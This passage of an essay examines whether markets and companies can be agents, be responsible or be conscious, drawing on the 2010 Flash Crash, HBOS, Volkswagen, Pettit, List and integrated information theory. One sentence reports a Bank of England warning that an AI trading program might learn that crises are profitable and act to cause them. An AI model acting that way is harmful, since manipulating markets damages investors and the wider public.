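Suppose a farmer owns 12 sacks of wheat and a weaver owns 12 bolts of cloth, and both want to consume wheat and cloth in equal amounts. If a sack costs the same as a bolt, each ends up with six sacks and six bolts. If a sack costs twice as much as a bolt, the farmer is richer and consumes eight of each, while the weaver can afford only four of each. Total demand for wheat is 12 sacks at any price, so although both people are rational, their rationality doesn't determine the price. If the weaver instead wants two bolts with every sack, doubling the price of a sack from one bolt to two raises total demand for wheat from 10 sacks to 11.

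The theorem generalizes this. Total demand has to change without sudden jumps, depend only on relative prices, and be consistent with people paying for what they buy with what they sell. Except at prices close to zero, it can take any shape that meets these conditions. For each such shape, there is a population of rational people, no larger than the number of goods, that would produce it.

Alan Kirman concluded in 1992 that economists have no general justification for treating an economy of rational individuals as one representative person. Even where total demand looks like one person's choices, the representative person may prefer the first of two policies when every actual person prefers the second. The credit committee that lent to the printer also went against the wishes of all its members, but it had a procedure that produced the decision, whereas the representative person's preference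 exists only in the economist's model.

The theorem implies that we can't infer that a market is rational just because its traders are. A market can still behave like one rational agent, because total demand is well behaved if people's tastes and incomes take certain special forms. Similarly, the citizens' preferences in the pollution simulation added up to a national goal of the same form. The theorem is also consistent with individualism, because anyone who knew each person's tastes and possessions could calculate total demand from them.

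### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two main market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September. According to the report's summary, reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 per cent.

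At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a fund against a fall in the shares it already held. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The fund's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

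High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the report's finding that, in the 14 seconds after 2.45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program's formula did not separate this churning from real demand, so those trades alone justified selling another 2,430 contracts over the next minute.

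By 2.45:28, standing orders to buy had fallen below 1 per cent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40.

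*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. It classifies 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders. Their combined holdings had never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of slower intermediaries had never exceeded about 1,500, so the two groups could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale. Second by second, the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days, while the slower intermediaries' pattern changed.

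The most active traders therefore behaved much as usual while the market moved in an extraordinary way. But they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price fell further, and in a 2014 version of the paper Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, says that "there was no one culprit" and mentions bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. This is fair, but the decision to run the selling program without a price limit mattered a lot, because a limit would have stopped the selling as the price fell. The crash therefore depended more on particular people than the efficiency of Gode and Sunder's auctions did. Nobody intended the crash, though, since the fund wanted protection and the high-frequency traders wanted small, quick profits.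 The exchange paused trading under a rule it had for such cases.

Newer software may make traders behave more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms could come to rely on a few similar AI models, take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a trading program might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause them. In that case there might be an agent behind a crash, but it would be the program or the firm that ran it, not the market it manipulated.

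### A bank, a clearing house, a central bank and a market

A clearing house is a company that deals with the buyer and the seller separately, so neither has to worry about whether the other can pay. It collects collateral from its members and asks for more when prices become volatile. List's conditions apply to it much as they do to the bank that adjusts its deposits.

| | What carries information | What sets the goal | What acts on both |
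|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Report on defaults | Board's ceiling | Credit department |
| Clearing house | Records of members' positions and price swings | Rule that collateral must cover a large member's failure | Risk managers who demand collateral |
| Central bank | Inflation forecasts | Inflation target | Committee that sets interest rates |
| Market | Prices | Only the traders' separate aims | Only the traders' separate acts |

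The first three pass if their parts work together. A clearing house that required the same collateral in calm and crisis would only be following a habit. An institution that passes isn't necessarily good for the market. For example, a clearing house that demands more collateral in a panic protects itself, but its members may have to sell assets to pay, which pushes prices down further.

The best candidate for a market's goal is balancing supply and demand. If bakers charge too much, loaves go unsold and the price falls, much as List and Pettit's robot sets a fallen cylinder upright. But one could reprogram the robot to lay cylinders flat, and the bank's board could raise its ceiling while everyone in the bank kept the same private aims. The bread market has no equivalent of the program or the ceiling. To make it do anything other than balance supply and demand, one would have to change what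 bakers and customers want, or the rules they trade under.

### Systems that run themselves

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann would reject looking for a market's goal among its traders. He held that social systems consist of communications, and that people are part of those systems' environment. In his theory, the economy consists of payments. Each payment gives somebody the means to make another, so the system keeps producing its own elements. Outside events affect the economy only through what people pay. A flood, for instance, affects it through insurance claims and cancelled orders.

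This is a serious argument for irreducibility, because the chain of payments continues whoever makes them, but it is a weaker argument for agency. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who applied Luhmann's ideas to companies, argued that an organization becomes a collective actor when its communications attribute actions to it and later communications build on those attributions. A bank's minutes record that the bank approved a loan, and its staff then treat the loan as the bank's commitment. Journalists write that "the markets punished the pound", but that description doesn't bind any trader. Luhmann thought that organizations can communicate with the outside world in their own name, but that the economy as a whole can't.

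Karl Marx gave a more ambitious version in *Capital* (1867), where he described capital as value that expands itself and the capitalist as capital personified. A mill owner turns money into cloth and the cloth into more money. He has to reinvest the gain, because if he spends it on himself, rivals who reinvest theirs will undersell him and he will eventually lose the mill to one of them. Capital therefore grows whatever individual owners want. DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* gives a looser modern version, in which markets are "slow-AI" systems that process information, coordinate millions of people and can be terrifying to those caught in them.

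Marx's argument is the right kind of argument against individualism, because a pattern that persists after every mill owner is replaced does not depend on the owners' characters. DeLong's comparison shows less, because a system can process information without pursuing a goal, as a telephone network does.

### What a goal of the market would predict

Anyone who thinks that capital pursues its own growth should be able to name something it would do that self-interested owners under competition would not. Both accounts predict reinvestment, so reinvestment can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ when what is best for each owner is bad for total capital.

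Suppose ten funds hold the same bond while investors are nervous. If all ten keep it, each holding will be worth £9.5 million at the end of the month. A fund that sells while the others wait gets £9.8 million. If they all sell, each gets £7 million, and a fund that waits while the others sell is left with £6 million. Selling pays better whatever the others do, so if each fund follows its own incentives, they all sell and end up with £70 million between them. A market that pursued capital growth would keep the bonds, which would then be worth £95 million in total.

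Real panics look more like the first prediction. When people have avoided the worse outcome, they have usually needed an organization to coordinate them. In September 1998, after Russia's default, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse, and a rushed sale of its assets would have hurt all its creditors. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the big banks together, and 14 firms put about $3.6 billion into the fund.

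The only evidence that capital wants to grow is that it usually does, so the times when it destroys itself count against the claim. A defender could say that agents also act against their own goals, as people do when they panic, but we have other evidence of what those people want, such as what they say and what they do when calm. Marx's followers sometimes answer that crises clear away weak firms and prepare for further growth. But if growth and collapse both serve the goal, knowing the goal doesn't help anyone predict which will happen next.

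Facts about the market as a whole can still be informative. An observer who knew how few contracts the intermediaries were willing to hold could have predicted that selling 75,000 quickly would cause trouble, without knowing who any of the traders were or assuming the market had a purpose. The prediction for the ten funds would change if one company managed them all. The company would keep the bonds, and it would be the agent.

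## Whether an organization can be responsible in its own right

If one company managed all ten funds and sold every bond in a panic, the decision to sell would be its own. The company still might not deserve blame, because some agents can't be blamed for what they do. A fox that kills hens has beliefs and goals, but we don't think it has done wrong.

### Pettit's three conditions

Philip Pettit gave the best-known argument for corporate responsibility in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007). He holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

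1. It faces a significant choice, in which one option is better than another, or one is right and another wrong.
2. It can judge the options, because it understands what is at stake and has access to the evidence.
3. It has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

The fox fails the second condition, and a sleepwalker fails the third. If group agents exist, many of them meet the first condition. A bank, for example, faces a significant choice whenever it considers a loan that the borrower probably can't repay.

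Pettit thinks companies can meet the second condition too, because a board can put a moral question on its agenda as easily as a question about default rates. List points out that many organizations have compliance departments and ethics committees. He borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for an organization that outsiders can challenge with moral reasons and that can give reasons in reply. List thinks it doesn't matter if a bank responds to such reasons only because some of its staff do, as long as the bank as a whole responds.

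The third condition is the hardest for a company to meet. A bank acts only through people, and if the loan officer controls whether the letter refusing the baker a loan goes out, there seems to be nothing left for the bank to control. Pettit compares the bank to a closed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule breaks the glass, but the water's temperature makes it almost certain that some molecule will. Likewise, one officer signs the letter, but the bank's rules and supervision ensure that some officer would sign it.

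This shows that the officer and the bank can both control the same event. It doesn't yet show that the bank can be responsible, because temperature can also control an event and nobody blames it. Pettit's condition also requires the bank to be able to change course because it judges its conduct to be wrong. A written code of ethics is weak evidence of that ability, and a past decision to drop a profitable product because the bank's ethics committee objected would be better evidence.

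### Who was to blame for HBOS

HBOS was a British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. It grew quickly, partly by lending to property companies, and in 2008 only a takeover and public money saved it from collapse. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, found that bonuses in the corporate lending division rewarded revenue rather than careful lending, and that staff saw risk management as a constraint on their business.

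List thinks the members of a group agent share responsibility for what it does only if they played one of three roles. People have an enacting role if they knowingly and willingly carry out the group's decisions, for example as managers. Directors, owners and regulators can have an authorizing role, and founders and policy makers can have an organizational-design role. A clerk who typed the contracts without knowing what was in them contributed to what the group did but had none of these roles.

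The roles fit HBOS fairly well. Peter Cummings, who ran the corporate division, had an enacting role. Lord Stevenson, who chaired the board, had an authorizing role. Sir James Crosby, the chief executive until 2006, had a design role, since a parliamentary commission described him in 2013 as the architect of the bank's strategy. The commission placed the main responsibility on Stevenson, Crosby and Crosby's successor, Andy Hornby. But the regulator punished only one of the four, Cummings, whom it fined £500,000 and banned from senior jobs in the industry.

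Many philosophers suspect that some blame is left over in such cases. List adapts a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, on which a responsibility gap occurs when:

- a "merely minimal agent", which can act but which nobody treats as responsible, does something;
- no one else is fully responsible for it; and
- a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

A single banker who had gambled with his customers' savings as HBOS did would certainly have been responsible. It is harder to establish whether no one other than the bank was fully responsible. An individualist can add up the blame due to the three leaders, the directors who asked too few questions, the managers who designed the bonuses and the lenders who knew better, and conclude that none is missing. Blame has no unit, so it is hard to prove that the total falls short. The lack of penalties doesn't prove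 it either, because regulators may fail to punish people who are guilty. The same is true of the collapsed prosecution of the ferry company, List's own example of a gap.

Bankers often described a shortfall in individual responsibility. *Did you ever expect a corporation to have a conscience*, which draws on interviews with 33 Wall Street bankers between 2008 and 2010, concludes that responsibility for complex failures "becomes diluted within the collective", and that people could accept it only as members of an institution at fault. The bankers had an obvious motive for seeing things this way, but Thompson (2017), who does not, describes the same difficulty as the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organization's decisions that it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible, and blaming only individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented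 the harm.

Dempsey and Sorell (2018) raise the possibility that only governments, regulators and companies are large enough to be responsible for something like the financial crisis. Size alone is a poor reason to think so, because one person with a match can burn down a forest. A better reason would be that no individual could have foreseen or prevented the harm, while an organization could have done both.

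Kendy Hess's 2018 paper on blame for the financial crisis is titled *Who's Responsible? (It's Complicated.)*. The announcement of her Oxford talk, Saïd Business School's *Avoiding the blame game*, suggests that "Who can fix this?" might be a better question. Dempsey (2015), in *Who Bears Responsibility for the Financial Crisis?*, also says the aim is not a witch hunt but to help the financial sector decide what to do next. For HBOS, the answer to "Who can fix this?" is fairly clear. The bank could change its bonus scheme, but its former leaders could not once they had left. But being able to fix something is not the same as deserving blame for it, since a new owner can repair a roof that somebody else damaged.

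A gap also can't prove that the company was responsible. In List's example, a hurricane may do enormous damage for which few people are to blame, but the hurricane isn't to blame either. To be responsible, HBOS would have to meet Pettit's conditions, and its control is open to doubt. If its bonuses and weak checks prevented it from acting on warnings, it could argue that it was unable to do better, which would make the worst-run banks the least blameworthy.

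One reply is that people can be blameworthy for losing control, as a drunk driver is. This reply applies to HBOS if it was once capable of careful lending and weakened its own checks. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that treating organizations as responsible can make them so, much as teenagers can become responsible when parents give them responsibilities slightly before they are ready. This is a good reason to hold a bank responsible in future, but it doesn't show that the bank deserved blame for what it did before. To deal with the problem in advance, List proposes that society allow powerful organizations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. Regulators could also require them to have enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they do.

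### Whether only people originate acts

Pettit's argument needs two premises:

Premise 1: Any agent that meets the three conditions is fit to be held responsible.

Premise 2: Some companies meet the three conditions.

Manuel Velasquez, whose objection to French came up earlier, would deny Premise 2. He argued in 1983 that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originated it, by forming an intention and carrying it out through bodily movements they directly control. A company can act only through the bodies of its members, who already control those bodies themselves. David Rönnegard reaches a similar conclusion in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), arguing that a moral agent must be able to form intentions and choose autonomously which to act on, and that only a company's members can do this.

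The requirement of direct bodily control is too strict. A general who orders a massacre may do nothing but speak, and we blame him for the massacre as well as for the order. Velasquez could answer that the general had the intention himself, and that every corporate instruction also starts with some person. That is often true, but it is hard to say who intended the loan to the printer when three department heads signed it off and each thought it was a mistake. Velasquez can say that nobody did, and that the loan was an accident of procedure. Someone who thinks the procedure gives the bank intentions of its own will disagree. Velasquez's objection therefore depends on the earlier dispute about whether groups are agents, and adds little to it.

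### Blame and feelings

In "Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation" (2017), Amy Sepinwall argues that only something capable of emotion is a fitting target of blame, which rules out corporations. In her view, blame calls on wrongdoers to feel guilty, and a corporation can't feel anything.

According to Shoemaker (2019), people think that some companies deserve their anger, but when people direct anger at these companies, the companies "seem to disappear as blameworthy and responsible agents". He argues that this conflict is only apparent, because there are several kinds of responsibility. His book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) distinguishes having a bad character, being able to answer for one's judgments, and being a proper target of anger. Under this distinction, one could ask HBOS to justify its lending even if it made no sense to be angry with it.

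Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that a company's expressions of guilt and sorrow need not be "mere crocodile tears". They think some organizations have their own equivalents of beliefs, desires and intentions, and can have equivalents of moral emotions as well. Guilt leads people to admit a wrong, apologize, make amends and behave differently. Suppose a bank finds that it has overcharged its borrowers. It could hire a publicist, apologize, and bring the charges back a year later under another name. But if it repaid the borrowers before any court ordered it to, abolished the charges, and kept to that decision when profits fell, it would be doing most of what guilt would make a person do.

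Sepinwall can reply that this account leaves out the feeling of guilt, which is what matters. We can test this by imagining a woman who has never felt guilt but always recognizes when she has wronged someone and puts it right. If she cheated a customer, most people would probably still blame her. They might be less angry if they learned that she felt no guilt, so Sepinwall may be right about anger but wrong about blame in general. If guilt must be painful, Sepinwall's objection stands unless companies are conscious.

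### Goals that others put there

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä also object to Premise 1, because it ignores how an agent came to have its goals. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. If a hypnotist gave a kind man an overwhelming interest in cheating pensioners, and the next morning the man planned carefully and did exactly what he wanted, many people would excuse him, at least at first, because the hypnotist bypassed his ability to assess his own values. In 2019, Hakli and Mäkelä argued that robots would lack autonomy for this kind of reason even if they had every other capacity that moral agency requires. List cites them as opponents of corporate responsibility too, since a company likewise gets its goals from its founders and managers.

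List notes that parents shape their children's characters but are not normally responsible for what the children do as adults. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that children gradually assess what they were taught and reject some of it. A bank does something similar if its board reviews ten years of losses and lowers the ceiling on defaults in response, since it is revising a goal in light of its own experience. If a new owner orders the change, it looks more like hypnosis. The objection is therefore more convincing for a subsidiary that takes all its orders from a parent company than for a bank that has spent forty years revising its own policies.

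Hess argues that companies act freely. She grants that they can look like puppets, but says that they act from their own "actional springs" and respond to reasons. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reaches the same conclusion by extending three conditions for free will from people to AI systems and companies: being an intentional agent, having alternative possibilities to choose from, and having causal control over what one does.

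List argues that a company can have alternatives even if the laws of physics determine everything its employees do, because what is possible depends on the level of description. When the bank's report shows restaurant defaults above the board's ceiling, millions of different states of the employees' brains are compatible with that fact. Some lead the bank to ask for larger deposits, and others lead it to sell the loans or stop lending to restaurants. So even if each brain state allows only one outcome, the facts about the bank leave several open. List thinks these are the possibilities that matter when the bank is the one choosing.

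Tomorrow's weather is also open given only today's temperature and pressure, but it fails List's first condition because it isn't an agent. His condition of causal control matters more for companies. It relies on the same difference-making idea of causation as his work with Spiekermann, so the choice to raise the deposits was the bank's if it depended on the ceiling, and a manager's if it depended on who was at work that day.

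List's standard for free will excludes some companies. He says that we shouldn't ascribe free will to a chess computer, because we can explain its moves equally well without mentioning choice. A bank that applies a thirty-year-old lending rule and never checks the results would fail for the same reason. List considers free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral judgment.

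This doesn't fully answer Hakli and Mäkelä. The checklist doesn't cover where an agent's goals came from, so the hypnotized man passes it. List has shown that a company can have free will in his sense, but Hakli and Mäkelä would say that responsibility also requires a suitable history.

### Which people make up the company

In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) grants that group agents may exist but denies that a large company is one. His main example is Volkswagen, where managers had engineers design devices that detected emissions tests and made diesel cars seem cleaner than they were.

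Strudler asks which people make up the agent that installed Volkswagen's defeat devices. If the agent is only the managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them. If it is all the employees, something must unite them, but most knew nothing about the devices and did unrelated work, such as fitting windscreens or serving lunch. He compares them to the crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates agree to turn south, and one of them turns the wheel while the enslaved crew scrub the deck. It is the pirates who turned the ship, not the people on board as a whole.

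According to Pettit, members commit themselves to stand by what their spokespeople say. Strudler replies that a Volkswagen electrician agrees to do wiring and has no reason to promise anything more. French relies on the company's decision structure. In response, Strudler imagines drawing up a chart that makes Boris Johnson and the reader members of his own organization, whose policy lets Strudler commit crimes. If Strudler then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, Johnson and the reader have no part in it.

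Michael Bratman divides an organization into a kernel of people who favour its rules and a penumbra of people who go along with them, perhaps only for the wages. Strudler tests this with the example of Gustav, who trims trees at Volkswagen, first as an employee and later as an outside contractor. As a contractor, Gustav still follows instructions from the kernel to get paid. Bratman adds that real members cooperate with the organization's wider system of rules, but Strudler thinks that someone who installs car seats does this no more than Gustav. Bratman's account would then cover managers and the people they recruit, probably in several separate groups.

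These objections are persuasive against the idea that employees have promised to support everything the company does, but less persuasive against corporate agency itself. Strudler assumes that people can be part of an agent only if their wills are suitably connected with its plans. On List's account, an organization is an agent if it has beliefs and goals as a whole and acts on them. The seat installer can then be part of Volkswagen because of where his work fits in, without being a party to the fraud, so blaming Volkswagen isn't a way of blaming him. Gustav shows that companies have vague boundaries, but cities do too, and this vagueness doesn't show that companies can't be agents.

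Blaming the company isn't redundant either, because managers leave. The parliamentary commission could criticize Crosby for his strategy, but he could no longer change the bank. Strudler's argument does raise the useful question of whether Volkswagen's normal procedures would have stopped the devices had anyone outside a small group known about them. If so, that group was probably to blame. If the procedures instead set targets that engineers could meet only by cheating, and discouraged questions about how they had met them, the case against the company is stronger.

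### Who pays, and who escapes

Strudler concludes that courts should stop prosecuting companies. Even people who reject his theory may agree, because shareholders pay a company's fine and its staff may lose their jobs. In 2002 a Texas jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm had employed about 85,000 people, but it had almost disappeared by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005. Regulators faced the same problem with HBOS. In 2012 they publicly censured Bank of Scotland but did not fine it, because taxpayers had already rescued the bank and would have paid twice.

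Prison sentences also hurt innocent people, such as the prisoner's children, and few people think this makes punishment unjust in general. Shareholders at least accept some risk when they invest. Strudler uses this point himself, since he thinks companies should pay for what their managers do even though the companies are not guilty of it. Victims can therefore receive compensation whichever side is right about responsibility. Employees are harder to protect, because they can't spread their risk across twenty jobs as an investor can across twenty companies.

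Strudler also considers the argument that convicting a company expresses society's condemnation when nobody can identify all the guilty individuals. He replies that this condemns the wrong party, and that prosecutors who mean to condemn certain unknown managers should say so. He is right if, as he argues, large companies are not moral agents and so can't be guilty. But if they can be guilty, a conviction may condemn the company's own rules and targets, which no sentence against a manager would do.

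A more practical worry is that blaming corporations shields guilty individuals. Managers can settle a case with the shareholders' money and keep their jobs. Brandon Garrett found that when American prosecutors made agreements sparing companies a trial between 2001 and 2012, they charged individuals in only about a third of the cases. This doesn't show that the agreements protected anyone, because the evidence against individuals may have been weak, but it is still a good reason not to let companies buy immunity for their managers. In 2015 the U.S. Justice Department told prosecutors to give companies credit for cooperating only if they disclosed the facts about every individual involved.

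Prosecutors can pursue both a company and its employees. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. That year, American judges sentenced one of its engineers to 40 months in prison and one of its managers to seven years.

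## Whether organizations are conscious or have interests of their own

Going to prison was bad for the Volkswagen engineer, and the criminal penalty against the company was bad for its shareholders, but it is less clear that the penalty was bad for Volkswagen itself. The theory that allows companies to be agents makes it hard to explain why they couldn't also have feelings, though few people think Volkswagen could feel the loss.

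### From agency to experience

Functionalism defines mental states by the job they do, so a default report can count as a bank's belief. Many functionalists define pain this way too. If pain is just whatever state results from damage and leads to avoidance, an organization with such a state is in pain.

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, tests functionalism with a thought experiment. Suppose we could write out a person's mind as a long table of simple instructions, each specifying what to do next given an internal state and an input. A billion people in China each receive a radio and a few simple instructions, and satellites show everyone the current state. For an hour, they jointly control an artificial body, which behaves exactly as the person would. According to functionalism, this system has the person's experiences. Block finds that absurd, and concludes that functionalists need to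 give a good reason to believe their theory.

Block answers that we know brains can have experiences, even if they seem no more likely to than the Chinese system, because we have brains and experiences ourselves. He adds that the system's designers built it to imitate a person, which explains its screams better than pain does. Similarly, when a bank's letter expresses deep regret, the simplest explanation is that the clerk who drafted it knows how people write when they are sorry.

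Even if the Chinese system were conscious, a bank might not be. The system copies everything a human mind does, but a bank may have states that work like beliefs without having any that work like pain.

### Why the United States might be conscious

A more direct argument for group consciousness comes from Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, which appeared in a journal the following year. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how their matter is organized, and not because they have immaterial souls. The argument asks materialists to accept four premises:

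1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require much intelligence.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Such aliens could have parts that are scattered in space, or parts that are themselves conscious, so neither feature rules out consciousness.
4. The United States has the features that materialists think make brains conscious, to at least the degree that rabbits do.

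Conclusion: If materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third premise with two invented species. A supersquid has most of its brain in a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals while they roam the sea. An anthead looks like a woolly mammoth, but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. Both species write, joke and discuss their feelings.

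Hilary Putnam would reject this premise, since he stipulated that nothing capable of pain has parts that are separately capable of pain. But his rule implies that you would stop being conscious if microscopic people moved into your head and each did the work of one neuron, even if you still behaved and described your experiences exactly as before. Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) defends a more sophisticated rule of this type. Schwitzgebel's *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* replies that Kammerer's rule looks ad hoc and might not exclude every actual group.

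The fourth premise is more doubtful. Schwitzgebel points out that the United States pursues goals, responds to attacks, and monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau. He compares the country with a brain, which has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Each of 300 million Americans has about 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye, and most of what they look at is the work of other people. If one part in 300 of this stimulation counts as communication, the country also has about 100 trillion connections.

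This calculation measures how much information reaches people's eyes, not how much it affects them. Schwitzgebel grants that most of it gets no further than their attention, but says the same of much of the traffic between neurons. David Chalmers objected in correspondence with him that the country's intelligence may come mainly from the intelligence of individual Americans, and only slightly from how they interact. If two clever people sat inside a robot and discussed how to steer it, few would think the robot was a third conscious being. Schwitzgebel replies that 300 million people exchange far more information than two, and that specialized parts of a rabbit's brain also do much of its thinking separately.

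Schwitzgebel is not sure what his argument proves. It may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, or a challenge to materialists to find a theory that rules this out. He thinks it may also be a reason to distrust any grand theory of minds.

### Awareness without feeling

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that organizations can be aware of things. In this sense, a bank is aware of rising defaults if the people who set its policy have access to this information and can report it to a regulator. List also compares his university's holiday closure, when it responds only to emergencies, to sleep. Philip Pettit's "Consciousness Incorporated" (2018) also defends a functional kind of consciousness for group agents, which is different from claiming that a company has sensations.

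To get from awareness to experience, we need what List calls a bridge principle, a rule that says which functional or physical features go together with experience. He reviews several candidates:

| What goes together with experience | Would a bank be conscious? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes | Simple robots would be conscious too |
| Thoughts about one's own mental states | Yes, if it keeps track of its own beliefs and goals | Most animals may lack such thoughts |
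| A living brain | No | It doesn't explain what is special about brains |
| A "global workspace" that shares information across the system | Yes, if it shares information in the right way | It may explain awareness only |
| Integrated information | Hardly at all | The theory is controversial |

List prefers the last of these, which comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another, so that cutting it in two would destroy much of what it does. Two observations support this. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems not to produce experience, and its parts work more independently. When researchers stimulate the cortex of someone who is awake with a magnetic pulse, complex activity spreads widely, whereas in an unconscious person the response stays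 local or becomes uniform.

Tononi's measure of integration is called Φ (phi). In the simplified version that List uses, one divides the system into two parts, A and B, and sets B's state at random. The uncertainty this creates about what A does next, given A's own present state, measures how much A depends on B. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the results:

Φ = (dependence of A on B) + (dependence of B on A)

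The division to use is the one that gives the lowest total relative to the size of the smaller part.

A very large organization can be very poorly integrated, as measured by Φ. Suppose a bank has two branches, and each month each branch lends either strictly or generously. If each repeats its own policy, neither depends on the other and Φ is 0. If each copies what the other did last month, randomizing one branch makes the other completely unpredictable. That is one bit of uncertainty in each direction, so Φ is 2. If the bank instead has 1,000 branches in a ring, and each copies its neighbour on the left, Φ is still only 2, because cutting the ring into two arcs of 500 branches leaves only one branch in each arc that depends on the other arc.

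List gives three reasons to think that real organizations have low Φ. Many consist of fairly self-contained units, such as departments. Even in a board of directors, if some members started acting at random, the others could carry on in a fairly orderly way. Most of the information processing in an organization happens inside individual members' heads. He concludes that a typical organization's Φ is well below that of a mouse's brain, and that what it is like to be one may be "(close to) nothing".

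Tononi's exclusion postulate gives him a further reason to deny that groups are conscious. It says that when one integrated system contains another, only the more integrated one is conscious. People are more integrated than their companies, so on this view the people are conscious and the companies are not. Schwitzgebel objects that one extra postal vote in a sufficiently complicated election could then make the electorate more integrated than any voter, and every voter would lose consciousness without noticing. List's main argument doesn't depend on this postulate.

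### Platoons and tennis partners

In *What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021), Kramer argued that List had picked the wrong groups. A company's HR department may not care what its PR department is doing, but soldiers in a platoon constantly tell one another where the enemy is and how much ammunition is left. If one player in a doubles match started moving at random, her partner would have to change everything he did. Long-standing couples often rely on each other to remember things, so some of what they know depends on both of them. Kramer thinks such groups might integrate enough information to be conscious.

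A conscious group's experience would be unlike ours. Kramer expects it to depend on the group's task, so a platoon might see and hear but have no sense of touch, and a company would have no experiences outside working hours.

These examples weaken List's claim about steering groups, because a tennis pair doesn't carry on normally when one player's behavior becomes random. They are weaker evidence that Φ is high. Kramer counts only information relevant to the group's task, whereas the measure List uses covers every physical dependence between the parts. Each tennis player's brain contains billions of neurons that affect one another directly, while the players influence each other only through what they see and hear. So the pair may be well integrated as a tennis team but poorly integrated as a physical system.

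Nobody has calculated Φ for a company or a mouse, so the comparison between them is an educated guess. Integrated information theory, which defines Φ, is also disputed. In 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. An experiment with 256 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested it against global workspace theory, and the results conflicted with important predictions of both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that does only mechanical calculation but has very high Φ. List can accept this example because his argument requires only that high Φ be necessary for a high level of consciousness, not sufficient. But if global workspace theory is right, a bank that circulates information well enough might qualify as conscious. List's argument therefore depends on integrated information theory, though rejecting that theory would not by itself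 be a reason to think that companies have feelings.

### What people say about companies

Block's argument relies on the intuition that a crowd of people can't have a joint experience, so it matters how widespread that intuition is. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about a fictional company, Acme, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences saying that Acme believed, intended or decided something all averaged above 5, while those saying that it was experiencing joy or getting depressed all averaged below 4.

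Some of the contrast may come from the wording. Knobe and Prinz compared a sentence saying that Acme was upset about a court ruling with one saying only that it was "feeling upset". In 2010, Adam Arico found that people were more willing to attribute feelings to groups when the sentence gave such context. The same year, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared Americans with people in Hong Kong and concluded, as List notes, that the intuition against group experience is partly specific to certain cultures.

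People who say that Acme believes something may also just mean that its staff believe it. Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols argued for this reading in 2013. A year later, Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues found evidence against it. The people they studied sometimes attributed a mental state to a group but not to any of its members. In the same project, brain regions involved in thinking about other people's minds were about as active when participants read about groups as when they read about individuals.

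These studies are evidence about how people think of companies, not about whether companies feel anything. But they make it risky to dismiss group consciousness as obviously absurd, and they may help explain how people treat companies. In four experiments published in 2015, Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found that people felt anger at companies that did wrong but little sympathy for companies that were victims.

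### Closing a solvent company

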